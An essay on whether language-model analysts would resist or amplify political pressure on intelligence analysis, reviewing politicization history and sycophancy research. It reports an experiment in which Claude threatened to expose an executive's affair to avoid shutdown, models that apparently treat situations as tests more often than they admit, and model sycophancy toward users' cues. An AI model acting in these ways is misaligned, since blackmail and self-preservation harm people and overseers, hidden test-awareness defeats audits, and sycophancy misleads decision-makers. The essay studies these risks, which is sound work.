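# Whether AI analysts would resist or amplify telling governments what they want to hear

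## Analysts, leaders and the language models entering intelligence work

Intelligence analysts read what a government's spies, satellites and intercepts have collected and write down what it probably means. They write for policymakers, the officials who make decisions about foreign affairs and security, up to the president or prime minister. Analysts are supposed to report what the evidence shows, whether or not it is welcome, but leaders have found many ways to get the answer they already preferred. The profession calls the result politicization. In the past few years, language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to draft and check some of this analysis. These models tend to agree with whoever is asking, which is much like the human fault of telling leaders what they want to hear. It isn't obvious whether they will leave leaders better or worse informed.

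### From a question to a judgment

*AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, so she delegates the observing to a service that can recruit someone who does. She also delegates the "sense-making" to an analyst, who turns scattered reports into an account of what is going on. This leaves her in an awkward position, because if she could easily check that account herself, she would not have needed to delegate it.

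Intelligence analysis often starts with a request from a senior official. In January 2025 Stephen Miller, the White House homeland security adviser, wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst then running intelligence programs at the National Security Council, passed the question on. Curlee (2026) recounts in *What They Want to Hear* that its wording nearly matched the legal condition for invoking the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798. It went to the National Intelligence Council, the most senior analytic body in the US system, whose task was to weigh the evidence and reach a consensus. The council concluded that the gang had not come at the Venezuelan president's direction, and its acting chair lost his job because of that answer.

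After receiving a request, analysts assess how far they trust each source, compare rival explanations and reach a judgment. Other offices then review and coordinate the draft. The US rules for this process are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203. It defines "unlikely" as a probability of 20 to 45 percent, "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55 percent and "likely" as 55 to 80 percent. Analysts must distinguish what the reports contain from their own assumptions and conclusions, and must explain any change from an earlier judgment.

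An analysis can be slanted toward what a policymaker wants to hear without containing a false statement. Changing a judgment from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance" is a small edit, but it may give a policymaker all the support they need for a speech.

ICD 203 requires analysts to be objective, to know their own assumptions and to consider contrary information. It also forbids them to shape an assessment to advocate for any audience, agenda or policy, or to let "the force of preference for a particular policy" influence a judgment.

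Analysts' independence matters for practical as well as moral reasons. Analysis shaped by the reader's preferences carries less information about the world, and the leader hears her own opinion back with an agency's authority attached. But independent analysts still need contact with policymakers. Curlee describes an argument, more than 70 years old, about how close the two should be. Sherman Kent, the founder of modern US analysis, wanted analysts to keep their distance. Decades later, Robert Gates warned that analysis detached from policymakers' actual questions would go unread. An analyst therefore has to know what the policymaker is worried about, and will usually have a fair idea of what she hopes to hear.

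### Politicization and the leader who has oversold

Politicization is the bending of intelligence analysis, or of its use, to fit a political preference. Curlee sorts it into four forms.

- Direct manipulation: someone demands a different conclusion, or installs managers who will deliver it.
- Indirect politicization: nobody gives an order, but repeated requests, the choice of questions and the granting of access make the wanted answer plain.
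- Cherry-picking: the analysis stays as it was, and officials go around it, promoting the stray report that fits while the dissents stay buried.
- Retaliation: firings, public denunciations and revoked security clearances punish the workforce, and everyone who watches learns what not to write.

Curlee thinks direct manipulation is the easiest form to recognize and perhaps the rarest, because it leaves evidence. The indirect form is probably the hardest to prove. It works by suggestion, and analysts who give way to it can tell themselves they were simply persuaded.

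She draws on Joshua Rovner's book *Fixing the Facts* to explain what causes all of these forms. Rovner argues that the trouble usually begins outside the agencies, when a leader sells a policy to the public harder than the evidence allows and stakes his credibility on a threat. The leader then needs the analysis to support his claims, because a candid assessment would embarrass him. If this is right, pressure on analysts depends less on a leader's character than on how far he has already committed himself, and it should be worst when a frank answer would be most useful.

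The word "politicization" needs care because, as Curlee notes, citing the scholar Richard Betts, analysts and policymakers tend to accuse each other of it whenever they disagree. Her own article attacks the second Trump administration, in which she served, and the administration insists that it is the one restoring objectivity. She concedes part of its case, acknowledging that a review by the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, identified problems with the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference. These included a compressed timeline and the inclusion of the Steele dossier, a file of allegations about Donald Trump, over the objections of senior analysts. She adds that a bipartisan Senate committee had examined the same assessment and upheld it.

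So a change in judgment after a policymaker complains proves little, because the complaint may have been a good one. One needs to know whether the analyst changed the judgment because of new evidence or better reasoning, or only because someone important disliked it. People who study language models have run into much the same difficulty.

### Language models and sycophancy

A language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, and they can connect it to tools such as a search engine or a store of intelligence reports. An AI analyst is a language model, with or without such tools, that drafts or reaches judgments on evidence for a government. What it writes depends on all the text it receives, including the reports, the phrasing of the question and any hint the user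 gives about the answer he wants.

Sycophancy is a model's shift away from its own reading of the evidence and toward what the user believes or wants. Training on human ratings encourages it, since people often rate agreement highly. It is hard to say when agreement is a fault, because a model that never agreed with anybody or ignored corrections would be useless.

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) classify a model's response as sycophantic when three conditions all hold. First, the user expresses or implies a belief, a preference or a view of themselves. Second, the response moves toward that cue. Third, the move damages what they call epistemic integrity, which is how well the response is grounded in evidence and corrects errors. For example, the response might leave a premise unexamined, misstate uncertainty or omit an alternative. Politeness, warmth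 and changes of view that follow from new evidence do not meet the third condition.

In their example, a user complains that his adviser is overreacting and that the introduction to his paper is surely clear enough for a top conference. One response says the draft has some strengths and suggests checking whether it motivates the problem and anticipates reviewers' concerns. The other says the adviser is probably too cautious and that the user shouldn't spend much time revising. Both responses are friendly and acknowledge his opinion, but only the second is sycophantic, because it expresses unsupported confidence about something uncertain.

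The rule applies to intelligence with little adjustment. Suppose an official asks an AI analyst whether a neighboring state ordered a cyberattack on a port, and mentions that the minister is sure it did. The reports are thin and on their own support a judgment of "roughly even chance". The analyst is being courteous if it acknowledges the minister's concern but keeps the odds at even. If the official adds a new intercept pointing to the neighbor, the analyst is justified in moving to "likely". Moving to "likely" without new evidence is sycophancy, even if the neighbor later turns out to be guilty.

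Researchers disagree about the last clause of that definition. Some would rather define sycophancy by factual error, which is easier to measure and reproduce. Li and colleagues accept that accuracy is an important reference point but think it misses failures to challenge a user's assumptions. Their argument seems stronger for intelligence work, because the policymaker has to act on the draft this week and the true answer may not emerge for years, if ever. Another objection is that standards of good reasoning differ between fields, so no general definition will work. Intelligence is better placed than most fields to meet this objection, because ICD 203 already sets out what a sound judgment needs. Its requirements on assumptions, uncertainty and alternatives overlap heavily with the kinds of damage Li and colleagues list.

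People do not always agree on how to apply the rule. In a pilot, three people used it to label 48 items. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed least, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue. The pilot is small, and the paper presents it as preliminary. Still, the disagreement about cues may matter, because indirect politicization depends on faint ones. For example, an official who asks the same question for the fourth time has expressed no belief, but any human analyst would know what he meant.

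### Where AI stands in intelligence work

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave the fullest public account of the agency's plans for AI at an event in Washington on April 9, 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. He said AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but would not do analysts' thinking for them. He expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely unsupervised) and the agency would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

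Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing the first report as the work of AI with no human involvement. It reported that AI coworkers would arrive in every analytic platform in two years. Neither outlet gave the report's subject or readership, so the milestone's significance is hard to judge. An intelligence report could be a routine summary of foreign broadcasts or an assessment of a nuclear program.

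The plan to have AI draft key judgments is also hard to reconcile with the promise that it will not do the thinking. Busy policymakers read the key judgments, and sometimes nothing else. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft can overrule it, but the draft already includes a likelihood term and a selection of alternative explanations.

An article in The Cipher Brief, an outlet for national security practitioners, reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. It also describes OSIRIS, a CIA system that summarizes open sources and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. The article enthusiastically predicts that an ambassador or military commander will one day question such a system directly in the half hour before a meeting. This would be a large change for politicization, because it would remove the human analyst who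 now stands between the wording of a policymaker's question and the agency's answer. The article also lists questions that Ellis said analysts were still working on, including how to source machine-assisted analysis and how much confidence to attach to it.

The direction has stayed the same since April. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) told a technology audience on June 30 that widespread adoption of AI was transforming the CIA, and that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course when needed. He too said that good intelligence would always require human judgment. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October. He now leads discussions of domestic technology policy, while his office keeps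 ICD 203, which a director can rewrite. One official is therefore in charge of both the standards for analysts and a large part of AI policy, though this is not evidence of pressure on any analysis.

Other countries are adopting AI for intelligence work too, but less is said about it in public. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) concludes that British intelligence agencies are likely using AI to summarize, translate and pick out key information, though Privacy International had to infer much of this from practice elsewhere and from what the tools can do.

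Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 study with Zoe Haver as lead author, drew on patents, procurement records and military journals. It judged that the Chinese military and defense industry had very likely adapted both foreign and domestic language models for intelligence tasks, including writing finished intelligence products. The study warns that models built to conform to Communist Party ideology, or trained on ideologically slanted analysis, could make Chinese intelligence less objective. Some Chinese researchers have the opposite worry. Scholars at a police university argued in 2024 that careless use of ChatGPT could weaken the party's ideological leadership of intelligence work, and they counted "ideological neutrality" among the suspect influences. Both worries assume that whoever builds a model can influence the conclusions of the analysis. Recorded Future cautions that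 its sources do not necessarily represent official policy and that vendors have reason to exaggerate.

### Three questions

Asking whether AI analysts would resist or amplify politicization runs together three questions, and settling one of them leaves the others open.

A policymaker's wording or reaction may change a model's answer even when the model and the evidence stay the same. This is sycophancy in the strict sense, and it resembles a human analyst changing an assessment because a general frowned at a chart. Researchers can study it by experiment because they can put the same question to the same model many times, which they can't do with a human analyst.

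A government could slant the whole system through its choice of vendor, the model's standing instructions, the reports the model can search and any further training. A model that never gave way to pressure from an individual user could still carry that slant. The nearest human equivalent in Curlee's scheme is installing leaders who will deliver the desired answer, but one altered model could reach every desk at once. Ellis said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its use of AI, and that it wanted several suppliers. That is a sensible way to buy software, but it also gives the agency some choice among the answers that different models tend to give.

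Leaders can cherry-pick even honest analysis. If an AI analyst resisted every hint, ran on scrupulous instructions and reported the odds correctly, its reader could still quote the one paragraph that helped him, or ask other systems until one gave a suitable answer. A single supporting document is enough for the leader Rovner describes, who has already told the public that there is a threat.

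## How human analysts come to write what leaders want

Analysts often write what leaders want without being asked. They know what the leader has said in public and have seen how the last piece of bad news was received, so they soften or drop judgments they expect to be unwelcome. This anticipatory self-censorship probably accounts for more politicization than orders do.

Superiors do sometimes openly interfere with analysts' reports. In March 2005 a general in Baghdad told Curlee, then a junior analyst, to get up from her laptop. He changed "minimal progress" to "progress", deleted a graph of rising attacks and told her to print the result, because he was due to speak to the president within the hour. She printed it. Paul Pillar spent 28 years at the CIA and was the senior US analyst for the Middle East when the Iraq war began. In *The Perils of Politicization*, he argues that such open pressure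 is uncommon and often fails, because it breaks the rules so plainly that analysts resent it and defend themselves. He thinks most politicization requires only that analysts know what policymakers want to hear and work in a hierarchy with those policymakers at the top.

### From a speech to a softened draft

The process usually starts when a leader publicly announces a policy and gives reasons for it. Any analyst who reads a newspaper can then work out which findings would support it. In 1962 the Kennedy administration had publicly played down the chance that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The board that spoke for the US intelligence agencies then estimated that the Soviets probably would not, which turned out to be wrong. Pillar counts this as politicization because the board's members knew the White House would not welcome the opposite answer. It could also have been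 an ordinary misjudgment of a reckless Soviet move.

Leaders can also skew analysis through the questions they ask. The George W. Bush administration repeatedly asked the intelligence agencies to look for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Even when analysts do every such search carefully, they can still produce a one-sided collection of evidence, because nobody spends as much time looking for evidence against the idea. Pillar describes how a policymaker sees the reports pile up and concludes that there must be something to the idea, forgetting that his own interest prompted them.

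Drafts go up through several layers of managers, who have to face the policymaker afterwards. When a draft is one the policymaker won't welcome, managers ask tougher questions, demand more proof and send it back more often. Suppose they pass nine in ten welcome drafts and five in ten unwelcome ones. If analysts honestly write ten of each, the policymaker sees nine papers that suit her and five that don't, even though no manager has altered a conclusion.

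Sometimes a manager goes further and pushes analysts toward a different judgment. John McCone, who ran the CIA under Kennedy, had lost standing at the White House over the Cuban estimate. A few months later, he sent back a pessimistic draft on Vietnam and told the analysts to heed officials who were more optimistic. They revised it. When events proved the first draft right, McCone apologized to the analysts and promised not to do it again.

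Analysts also see which work helps or hurts careers. Pillar lists penalties ranging from a biting remark by someone powerful, through accusations of not being a team player and exclusion from meetings, to the loss of a job. Praise has a similar effect, because a compliment from a senior policymaker is one of the best things that can happen to an analyst, and policymakers mostly compliment work that helps them. Each unwelcome paper also makes the next one riskier, so agencies limit how often they challenge policymakers. Pillar thinks resisting the claims about al-Qaeda left US analysts less willing to question what everyone believed about Iraqi weapons.

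Analysts have plenty of room to adjust their conclusions, because most intelligence questions are matters of degree, such as how fast an army is growing or how close a regime is to a terrorist group, and the evidence is usually thin. In August 1964 analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. A historian at the agency later called the decision an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted an attack and the analysts reported one, apparently wrongly, which helped to bring the United States into the Vietnam War. The evidence was so evenly balanced that a faint awareness of what the White House preferred would have been enough to sway them.

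An analyst may be able to tell leaders what they want to hear without changing the judgment. "X is true, apart from these three exceptions" leaves a very different impression from "X is false, apart from these three", even when the two mean the same thing. Moving a sentence out of the first paragraph can change what a busy reader takes away. An analyst can also avoid an awkward topic by writing about something else. Pillar thinks analysts make many of these adjustments unconsciously and would sincerely deny making them.

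Analysts can misjudge the leader, too. Oliver Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* retells the dispute over the number of guerrillas in Vietnam. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, found captured documents that put the number in one province at ten times the official figure, and his memo was put in a folder marked "indefinite hold". His colleague George Carver finally gave President Johnson the higher estimates, assuming this would end his own career, but Johnson thanked him. Four days later the president announced a bombing halt and said he would not run again. Carver's fear had some basis, since Johnson was known to treat contrary reports as disloyalty, but the president could evidently use bad news once somebody brought it to him.

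### Why agreeing with the boss pays

Analysts can come to write what leaders want even if they aren't cowards and their leaders aren't tyrants. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform whenever a supervisor measures their performance against her own opinion. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss hires an employee to find out some number of which she already has a rough estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can tell careful work from lazy work only by comparing the employee's answer with her estimate, so she pays more the closer it comes. This is reasonable, because an employee who has worked hard should land nearer the truth and therefore, on average, nearer to her estimate. But he can also get closer to it by spending his effort finding out what she thinks.

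Suppose the evidence points to 20 insurgent attacks last week, and the analyst's boss is a general. If the general has kept his opinion to himself, the analyst's best guess at it is his own figure, so he reports 20. Then he hears a rumor that the general believes the number is 10. If he is sure the rumor is true, he gains most by reporting 10. If he thinks the rumor and the evidence are equally good guides to the general's opinion, he reports 15. The general sees a figure fairly close to his own from an analyst he thinks is independent, and becomes more confident in his view. He can't easily correct for this bias, because an honest analyst whose evidence showed 15 would also report 15.

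An objective measure of performance weakens the effect. Let p be the chance that a reliable count turns up later and the general scores the analyst against that, rather than against his own opinion. Take the simple case where the analyst is sure the general believes 10, and let the penalty be the square of the gap between the report, r, and whatever the general scores it against. The analyst then expects a penalty of

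p × (r − 20)² + (1 − p) × (r − 10)²

which is smallest when r = 10 + 10p. With no chance of a count he writes 10. A 20 percent chance brings him to 12, an even chance to 15 and a 90 percent chance to 19. Intelligence is badly placed here. An analyst who forecasts next week's battle will soon face the result, but one who assesses a foreign ruler's intentions may never find out whether he was right, and neither will his boss.

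Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both hard work and honest reporting. They may be right about contracts, but an intelligence agency that promotes people largely on their managers' impressions has nothing close to such a contract.

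Overcoming Bias raises a different objection. In this model, a boss should hide her opinion until the report is in, but real bosses of yes-men tend to announce theirs. The post attributes this to the bosses' own superiors, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. For political leaders the reason may be simpler, since a president can't publicly argue for a policy while keeping his view of the facts secret.

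In Latham's version of the theory, the result is the same when the president sincerely wants the truth. Suppose the president thinks it 80 percent likely that the Soviet Union has taken up a threatening posture. An excellent intelligence director is always right, so the president expects him to report a threat 80 percent of the time. An ordinary director who is right 70 percent of the time and reports honestly would report a threat 62 percent of the time. If the president initially thinks the two kinds of director equally likely, an alarming report raises his confidence that he has an excellent one to 56 percent, and a reassuring report lowers it to 34 percent. An ordinary director who wants to keep his job therefore has a reason to lean toward reporting threats. As with the general, the prospect of an outside check makes him more honest.

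### Soviet forces

Curlee's standard example of pressure without an explicit order is the US estimates of Soviet strategic forces in the 1970s, when the Nixon and Ford administrations kept pushing for harder judgments about Soviet capabilities.

Latham looked for signs of this across the whole Cold War. He compared about 300 top-secret estimates and forecasts of Soviet bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles with counts that independent researchers compiled after the Soviet collapse. He also measured how hawkish each president was. One version of this measure used defense speeches the president gave before he was cleared to read secret intelligence, so the intelligence could not have shaped them. More hawkish presidents got estimates that were higher relative to the later counts, by about 60 weapons per weapon system for each standard deviation of hawkishness. The pattern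 was stronger in forecasts than in estimates of current forces, as we would expect if analysts slant their work more when nobody can check it soon. Few people could read these reports, so the analysts are also unlikely to have been helping the president persuade the public.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The sample includes only seven presidents, the average error under Eisenhower is an outlier, and the results weaken when Latham measures errors in percentages. Tense times may also have produced both hawkish presidents and gloomy analysts. Latham tries to control for this but cannot rule it out.

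### Iraq's weapons

The United States justified its March 2003 invasion of Iraq by claiming that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear program. A National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, supported the claim. Searches after the invasion showed that it was wrong.

The leaders had committed themselves first. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, Vice President Dick Cheney was stating all three charges as fact before the estimate was finished. It was Congress that asked for the estimate, in September 2002. Cheney also went to CIA headquarters several times that year to question analysts about Iraq. Critics saw this as bullying, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that he had been "browbeating CIA analysts". But questioning analysts closely before a war is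 also part of a vice president's job, and the visits alone don't show whether he was bullying them or doing that job.

Analysts on other subjects could see that disagreement put their jobs at risk. War on the Rocks cites Richard Betts on attempts in this period to remove two officials whose findings on Cuba and Syria did not suit the administration: the senior intelligence officer covering Latin America and a biological weapons specialist at the State Department. Accounts of these episodes differ a good deal.

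Patricia Wald, a retired federal judge, gives the fullest available insider account of the errors. She sat on the Robb-Silberman commission, which President Bush appointed in 2004 to investigate them. In *Analysts and Policymakers*, Wald (2006) describes the evidence as very thin.

- The nuclear case rested on high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which had the most expertise, thought conventional rockets more likely.
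- The biological case rested on more than 100 reports from a defector known as Curveball. A foreign service held him and would not let Americans interview him. He had made it up.
- Analysts inferred growing chemical activity partly from satellite pictures of trucks. The apparent growth came at least in part from taking pictures more often.

These errors shared an assumption that Saddam was secretly rebuilding his arsenal. Wald writes that analysts in effect reversed the burden of proof and wanted positive evidence that he had no weapons. Nobody seriously examined the correct explanation, which was that he had destroyed the weapons and either failed to document it or wanted his neighbors to think he still had them. The public version of the estimate then sounded more certain than the classified version because it left out fifteen of the forty caveats.

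Two inquiries asked whether politics had caused any of this. The first was the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and went through over 30,000 pages of documents, but the White House refused to hand over the president's daily briefs. PBS (2004) reported that the committee found no evidence that officials had tried to "coerce, influence or pressure analysts" to change their judgments about the weapons. The members split by party only on this point. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, Republicans pointed out that no analyst had complained of pressure, while Democrats insisted that there was ample evidence of intimidation.

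The Robb-Silberman commission reached much the same verdict in March 2005. It concluded that the agencies had not made or changed any judgment in response to political pressure, although conventional wisdom about Saddam had affected their work (Conclusion 26, reproduced in OnTheIssues 2005). The analysts who worked on Iraqi weapons all told the commission that political pressure had not changed their judgments. But the commission added that they had worked in "an environment that did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom" (quoted in The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*). It had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence.

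The commission also found that the CIA's weapons analysis center had actively discouraged analysts from looking into its errors. A chemical weapons analyst in Iraq pressed for a reassessment of the claims about a large chemical program and had to leave the center. The commissioners blamed bad management, while the Carnegie Endowment (2005) saw a clear case of managers protecting an assessment that the White House had relied on. Because this happened after the invasion, it is better evidence of how the agency treated unwelcome findings than of how it had reached the original ones.

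Pillar argues that the inquiries looked for the wrong thing. They asked about pressure, which implies that somebody made a demand, but analysts who lean toward a known preference have no demand to report. He thinks awareness of what the White House wanted was "almost certainly" one reason nobody pushed the alternative explanations of Saddam's behavior. Slate's *The Big Idea* made a similar complaint at the time, adding that the commission had a strong incentive to keep politics out of its findings because it needed both the agencies and the president to accept its reforms.

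The one direct piece of evidence for Pillar's view comes from the commission's own interviews. Energy Department officials had rejected the theory about the tubes, the main support for the nuclear judgment, but they still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. According to Wald, one explanation they gave was that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. That explanation is about timing and politics rather than centrifuges.

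The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that intelligence reporting on Iraq shifted sharply during 2002, always toward a more dire threat, and asked what could explain the change if nobody had applied pressure. Latham adds that the reports restricted to the president were more alarmist than those for wider readers, which looks more like reinforcing a belief the president already held than manufacturing a public case.

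But much of this has a plausible innocent explanation. Saddam had owned and used these weapons, and he had obstructed inspectors for years, so an analyst could assume his weapons programs continued without considering what the White House wanted. Analysts could also dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau formally disagreed about the nuclear program, and its head, Carl Ford, told the commission that he had raised the doubts with senior officials before the invasion, as the Arms Control Association also reported. It seems that the assumption came first and would have produced a bad estimate anyway, and that knowing what the president wanted made people slower to question it, though nobody can say how much each contributed.

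### Firings, clearances and withdrawn reports

In the second Trump administration the penalties became public. On his first day back in office the president revoked the security clearances of 51 former officers who had spoken about Russian election interference. In May 2025 two senior analysts lost their jobs over the assessment of Tren de Aragua. After US strikes on Iran in June, the Defense Intelligence Agency produced a preliminary, low-confidence assessment that the damage was smaller than the president claimed. The administration later fired the agency's director, and Curlee says this assessment was the reason. In August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked 37 more clearances, including that of a respected expert on Russia.

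The CIA withdrew 19 finished reports or ordered substantial revisions to them, saying it was removing bias and restoring objectivity. Brian O'Neill, a former senior CIA officer, writes in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that an outside advisory board picked out the reports after reviewing hundreds of the agency's products. The CIA published redacted versions of three, on subjects such as gender roles in extremism and shortages of contraception during the pandemic. O'Neill read those three and found clear, properly sourced judgments and no policy advocacy, but outsiders can't check the other 16.

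These measures matter here mainly because of their effect on the analysts who remain. A clearance is a condition of the job and counts with outside employers too, and the government can revoke it with a phone call. Some of the punishments concerned work that was years old, so an analyst now has to guess what a future leader will want as well as the present one, and the safest response may be to say very little. O'Neill expects analysts to hedge, narrow what they will assess and avoid judgments likely to cause trouble. He and Curlee are both critics of the administration. Their prediction follows easily from Pillar's account and Prendergast's model, but neither critic gives an example of a draft that someone softened because of the firings.

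A public change of emphasis can leave it unclear whether intelligence was bent to suit a leader. *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* (Tompkins, 2025) describes how the president rejected the agencies' March 2025 judgment that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Gabbard then said that people had taken the judgment out of context, and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months. The judgment and her later claim might both be true, since one concerns what Iran was doing and the other what it was able to do, but her claim was much closer to what the president had been saying.

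The administration says it is cleaning up politicization it inherited. Gabbard's office said it had dismissed the senior analysts "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". Ratcliffe said agency heads had created a politically charged environment around the 2016 assessment of Russian interference, though the assessment's principal author denies that superiors interfered with the Russia findings.

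The argument has some merit. If analysts lean toward whoever is in power, they presumably leaned toward earlier presidents too. The former officials who defended the withdrawn CIA reports argued that the reports reflected the policy priorities of the time, and Pillar counts policymakers' choice of questions among the ways intelligence becomes politicized. But this doesn't show that the reports' conclusions were slanted, and revoking clearances is an odd way to respond to a badly chosen topic.

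Betts's *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* describes how each party accuses the other of corrupting intelligence analysis. Betts judges that abuses on Trump's side far outweigh any lapses by the agencies, but he expects the damage to outlast the argument about blame. He predicts that whichever party is out of power will assume the agencies are not objective, and that a later president who replaces Trump's appointees will seem to be taking revenge, even if he is trying to restore neutrality.

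Tompkins, a serving federal intelligence official who declines to take sides, compares politicization to inflation, because expecting either one can be enough to cause it. A policymaker who suspects bias can dismiss any report she dislikes and imagine that someone is withholding reports she would have liked. Some of his advice shows how far analysts have already adapted. He suggests that when a conclusion is unwelcome, they might instead publish a list of signs to watch for, which could make the analysis palatable enough to "survive publication and consumption". The policymaker would get the evidence but not the judgment, and an analyst who took this advice would be hard to distinguish from one who was censoring himself.

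Proof is scarce for much the same reason. A judgment that an analyst never wrote leaves no document, and a judgment shaded from "likely" to "roughly even chance" looks like caution, or like an honest mistake if it proves wrong. As a rough indicator, Tompkins notes that over fifteen years the space given to climate change and immigration in the agencies' annual threat assessment tended to follow each administration's priorities. He calls this anecdotal and thinks some of it is proper responsiveness to the reader. Asking analysts doesn't help much if they don't realize they are leaning toward what leaders want. Pillar points out that to settle a single case, one would have to know what the same service would have said on the same subject under a different policy.

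## The case that an AI analyst cannot be pressured

Most pressure on human analysts works because they have something to lose, such as a promotion, a clearance or a seat at the next briefing. A language model has nothing like that to lose. Some writers on intelligence therefore think machines might be harder to politicize than human analysts, and parts of their argument are right.

### The argument

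In its strongest form it has five premises.

- A model has no salary, promotion, clearance or pension, so a threat to its career has nothing to act on.
- It belongs to no rival office and has no patron, so a policymaker has less reason to suspect that its bad news serves somebody's agenda.
- An agency can keep it ignorant of who is asking.
- An agency can run it again on the same evidence and see whether the answer holds.
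- It doesn't tire of giving bad news, and the tenth unwelcome paper costs it no more than the first.

Analysts engage in anticipatory self-censorship only if they can guess what the leader wants and have some reason to care. If the premises hold, an AI analyst never has a reason to care, and the agency can usually withhold clues to what the leader wants.

Skiadas (2025) writes in *AI and ML as a Strategic Force Multiplier* that policymakers mistrust any source of power they don't control. He suggests that they could use intelligence from suitable AI models "without concerns about loyalty or conflicting interests". Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, points out in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026) that people betray their intelligence services for money, ideology or ego, or because someone coerces them, and that none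 of this applies to a model.

In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, retired officers who work at the US Army's staff college, imagine an AI skeptic as "the one incorruptible voice in the room". They think it would have discredited the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction by making policymakers face the possibility that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. That seems too hopeful, since any analyst in 2002 could have raised that possibility in writing, and a reader set on war could have ignored it. Woolley and McConnell acknowledge that developers would have to build such a system deliberately, and that ordinary compliant assistants may only produce better echo chambers.

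### How the premises hold up

A language model has no career to lose and cannot be prosecuted, and the contrast with human analysts has grown. Besides the firings and lost clearances, Betts describes an administration that contemplated indicting the Biden-era managers of the intelligence agencies.

Yet a model can behave as if it had something to lose. Graves describes an experiment from June 2025 in which Anthropic gave its language model, Claude, control of a fictional firm's email account. Claude learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Most of the 16 models Anthropic tested in similar setups showed some propensity to blackmail. The company has since reported a blackmail rate near zero for a newer model. Its latest explanation for the original behavior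 is that the training text contained a lot of fiction about machines that resist being switched off.

The scenario was artificial and unrelated to intelligence analysis, but it suggests that one can't predict what a model will do by listing its interests. A threat reaches a model as text, and text can change the output whether or not the model has anything at stake. If an official types that the agency scrapped the last system for giving this sort of answer, the remark might alter the model's next answer, and one would have to test the model to find out.

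Withholding the asker's identity from a model is a real advantage, because no agency can stop its human analysts from reading the newspaper. Removing a name is easy, but the question often identifies the asker anyway. With access to recent news, a model could connect the question about Tren de Aragua to the Alien Enemies Act as readily as Curlee did. Anonymity also has a drawback, since Gates's warning about analysis that ignores policymakers' real concerns applies to machines too. And if ambassadors and commanders start questioning these systems directly, no one will be there to remove their names.

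Being able to rerun the model is probably the most valuable item on the list, because it lets an agency come close to the comparison that Pillar thought would settle a human case. The agency can give the model the same reports with and without the minister's opinion in the request, run each version a hundred times, and compare the judgments.

But repetition also helps a policymaker who wants a particular answer. Suppose the evidence is ambiguous and the model produces "likely" in one run out of five. Someone who runs it ten times has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one "likely" to show to colleagues. Repetition works as a safeguard only if the agency records every run.

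A model may also respond differently when its input looks like a test. Anthropic has a tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. According to Graves, the tool's output suggested that two Claude models were treating situations as tests more often than their written answers indicated. An AI analyst that resists pressure during an audit might be less resistant in real use.

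As for fatigue, a new session does start with no memory of the last argument unless someone supplies it. Pillar observed that agencies ration their challenges to policymakers, and a model has no standing to protect. But agencies ration partly because readers have limited patience, and using a machine doesn't change that. After nine unwelcome papers from a system, a president can leave the tenth unopened. George Carver, who thought he was ending his career, could at least sit in front of Lyndon Johnson and make him listen.

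### Where the pressure goes instead

A policymaker who can't threaten the model can still threaten the careers of the people around it, and US law ensures that there are such people. McMahon (2024) notes that the act reforming the intelligence agencies after the September 11 attacks told the office of the Director of National Intelligence to make an individual or entity responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective and independent of political considerations.

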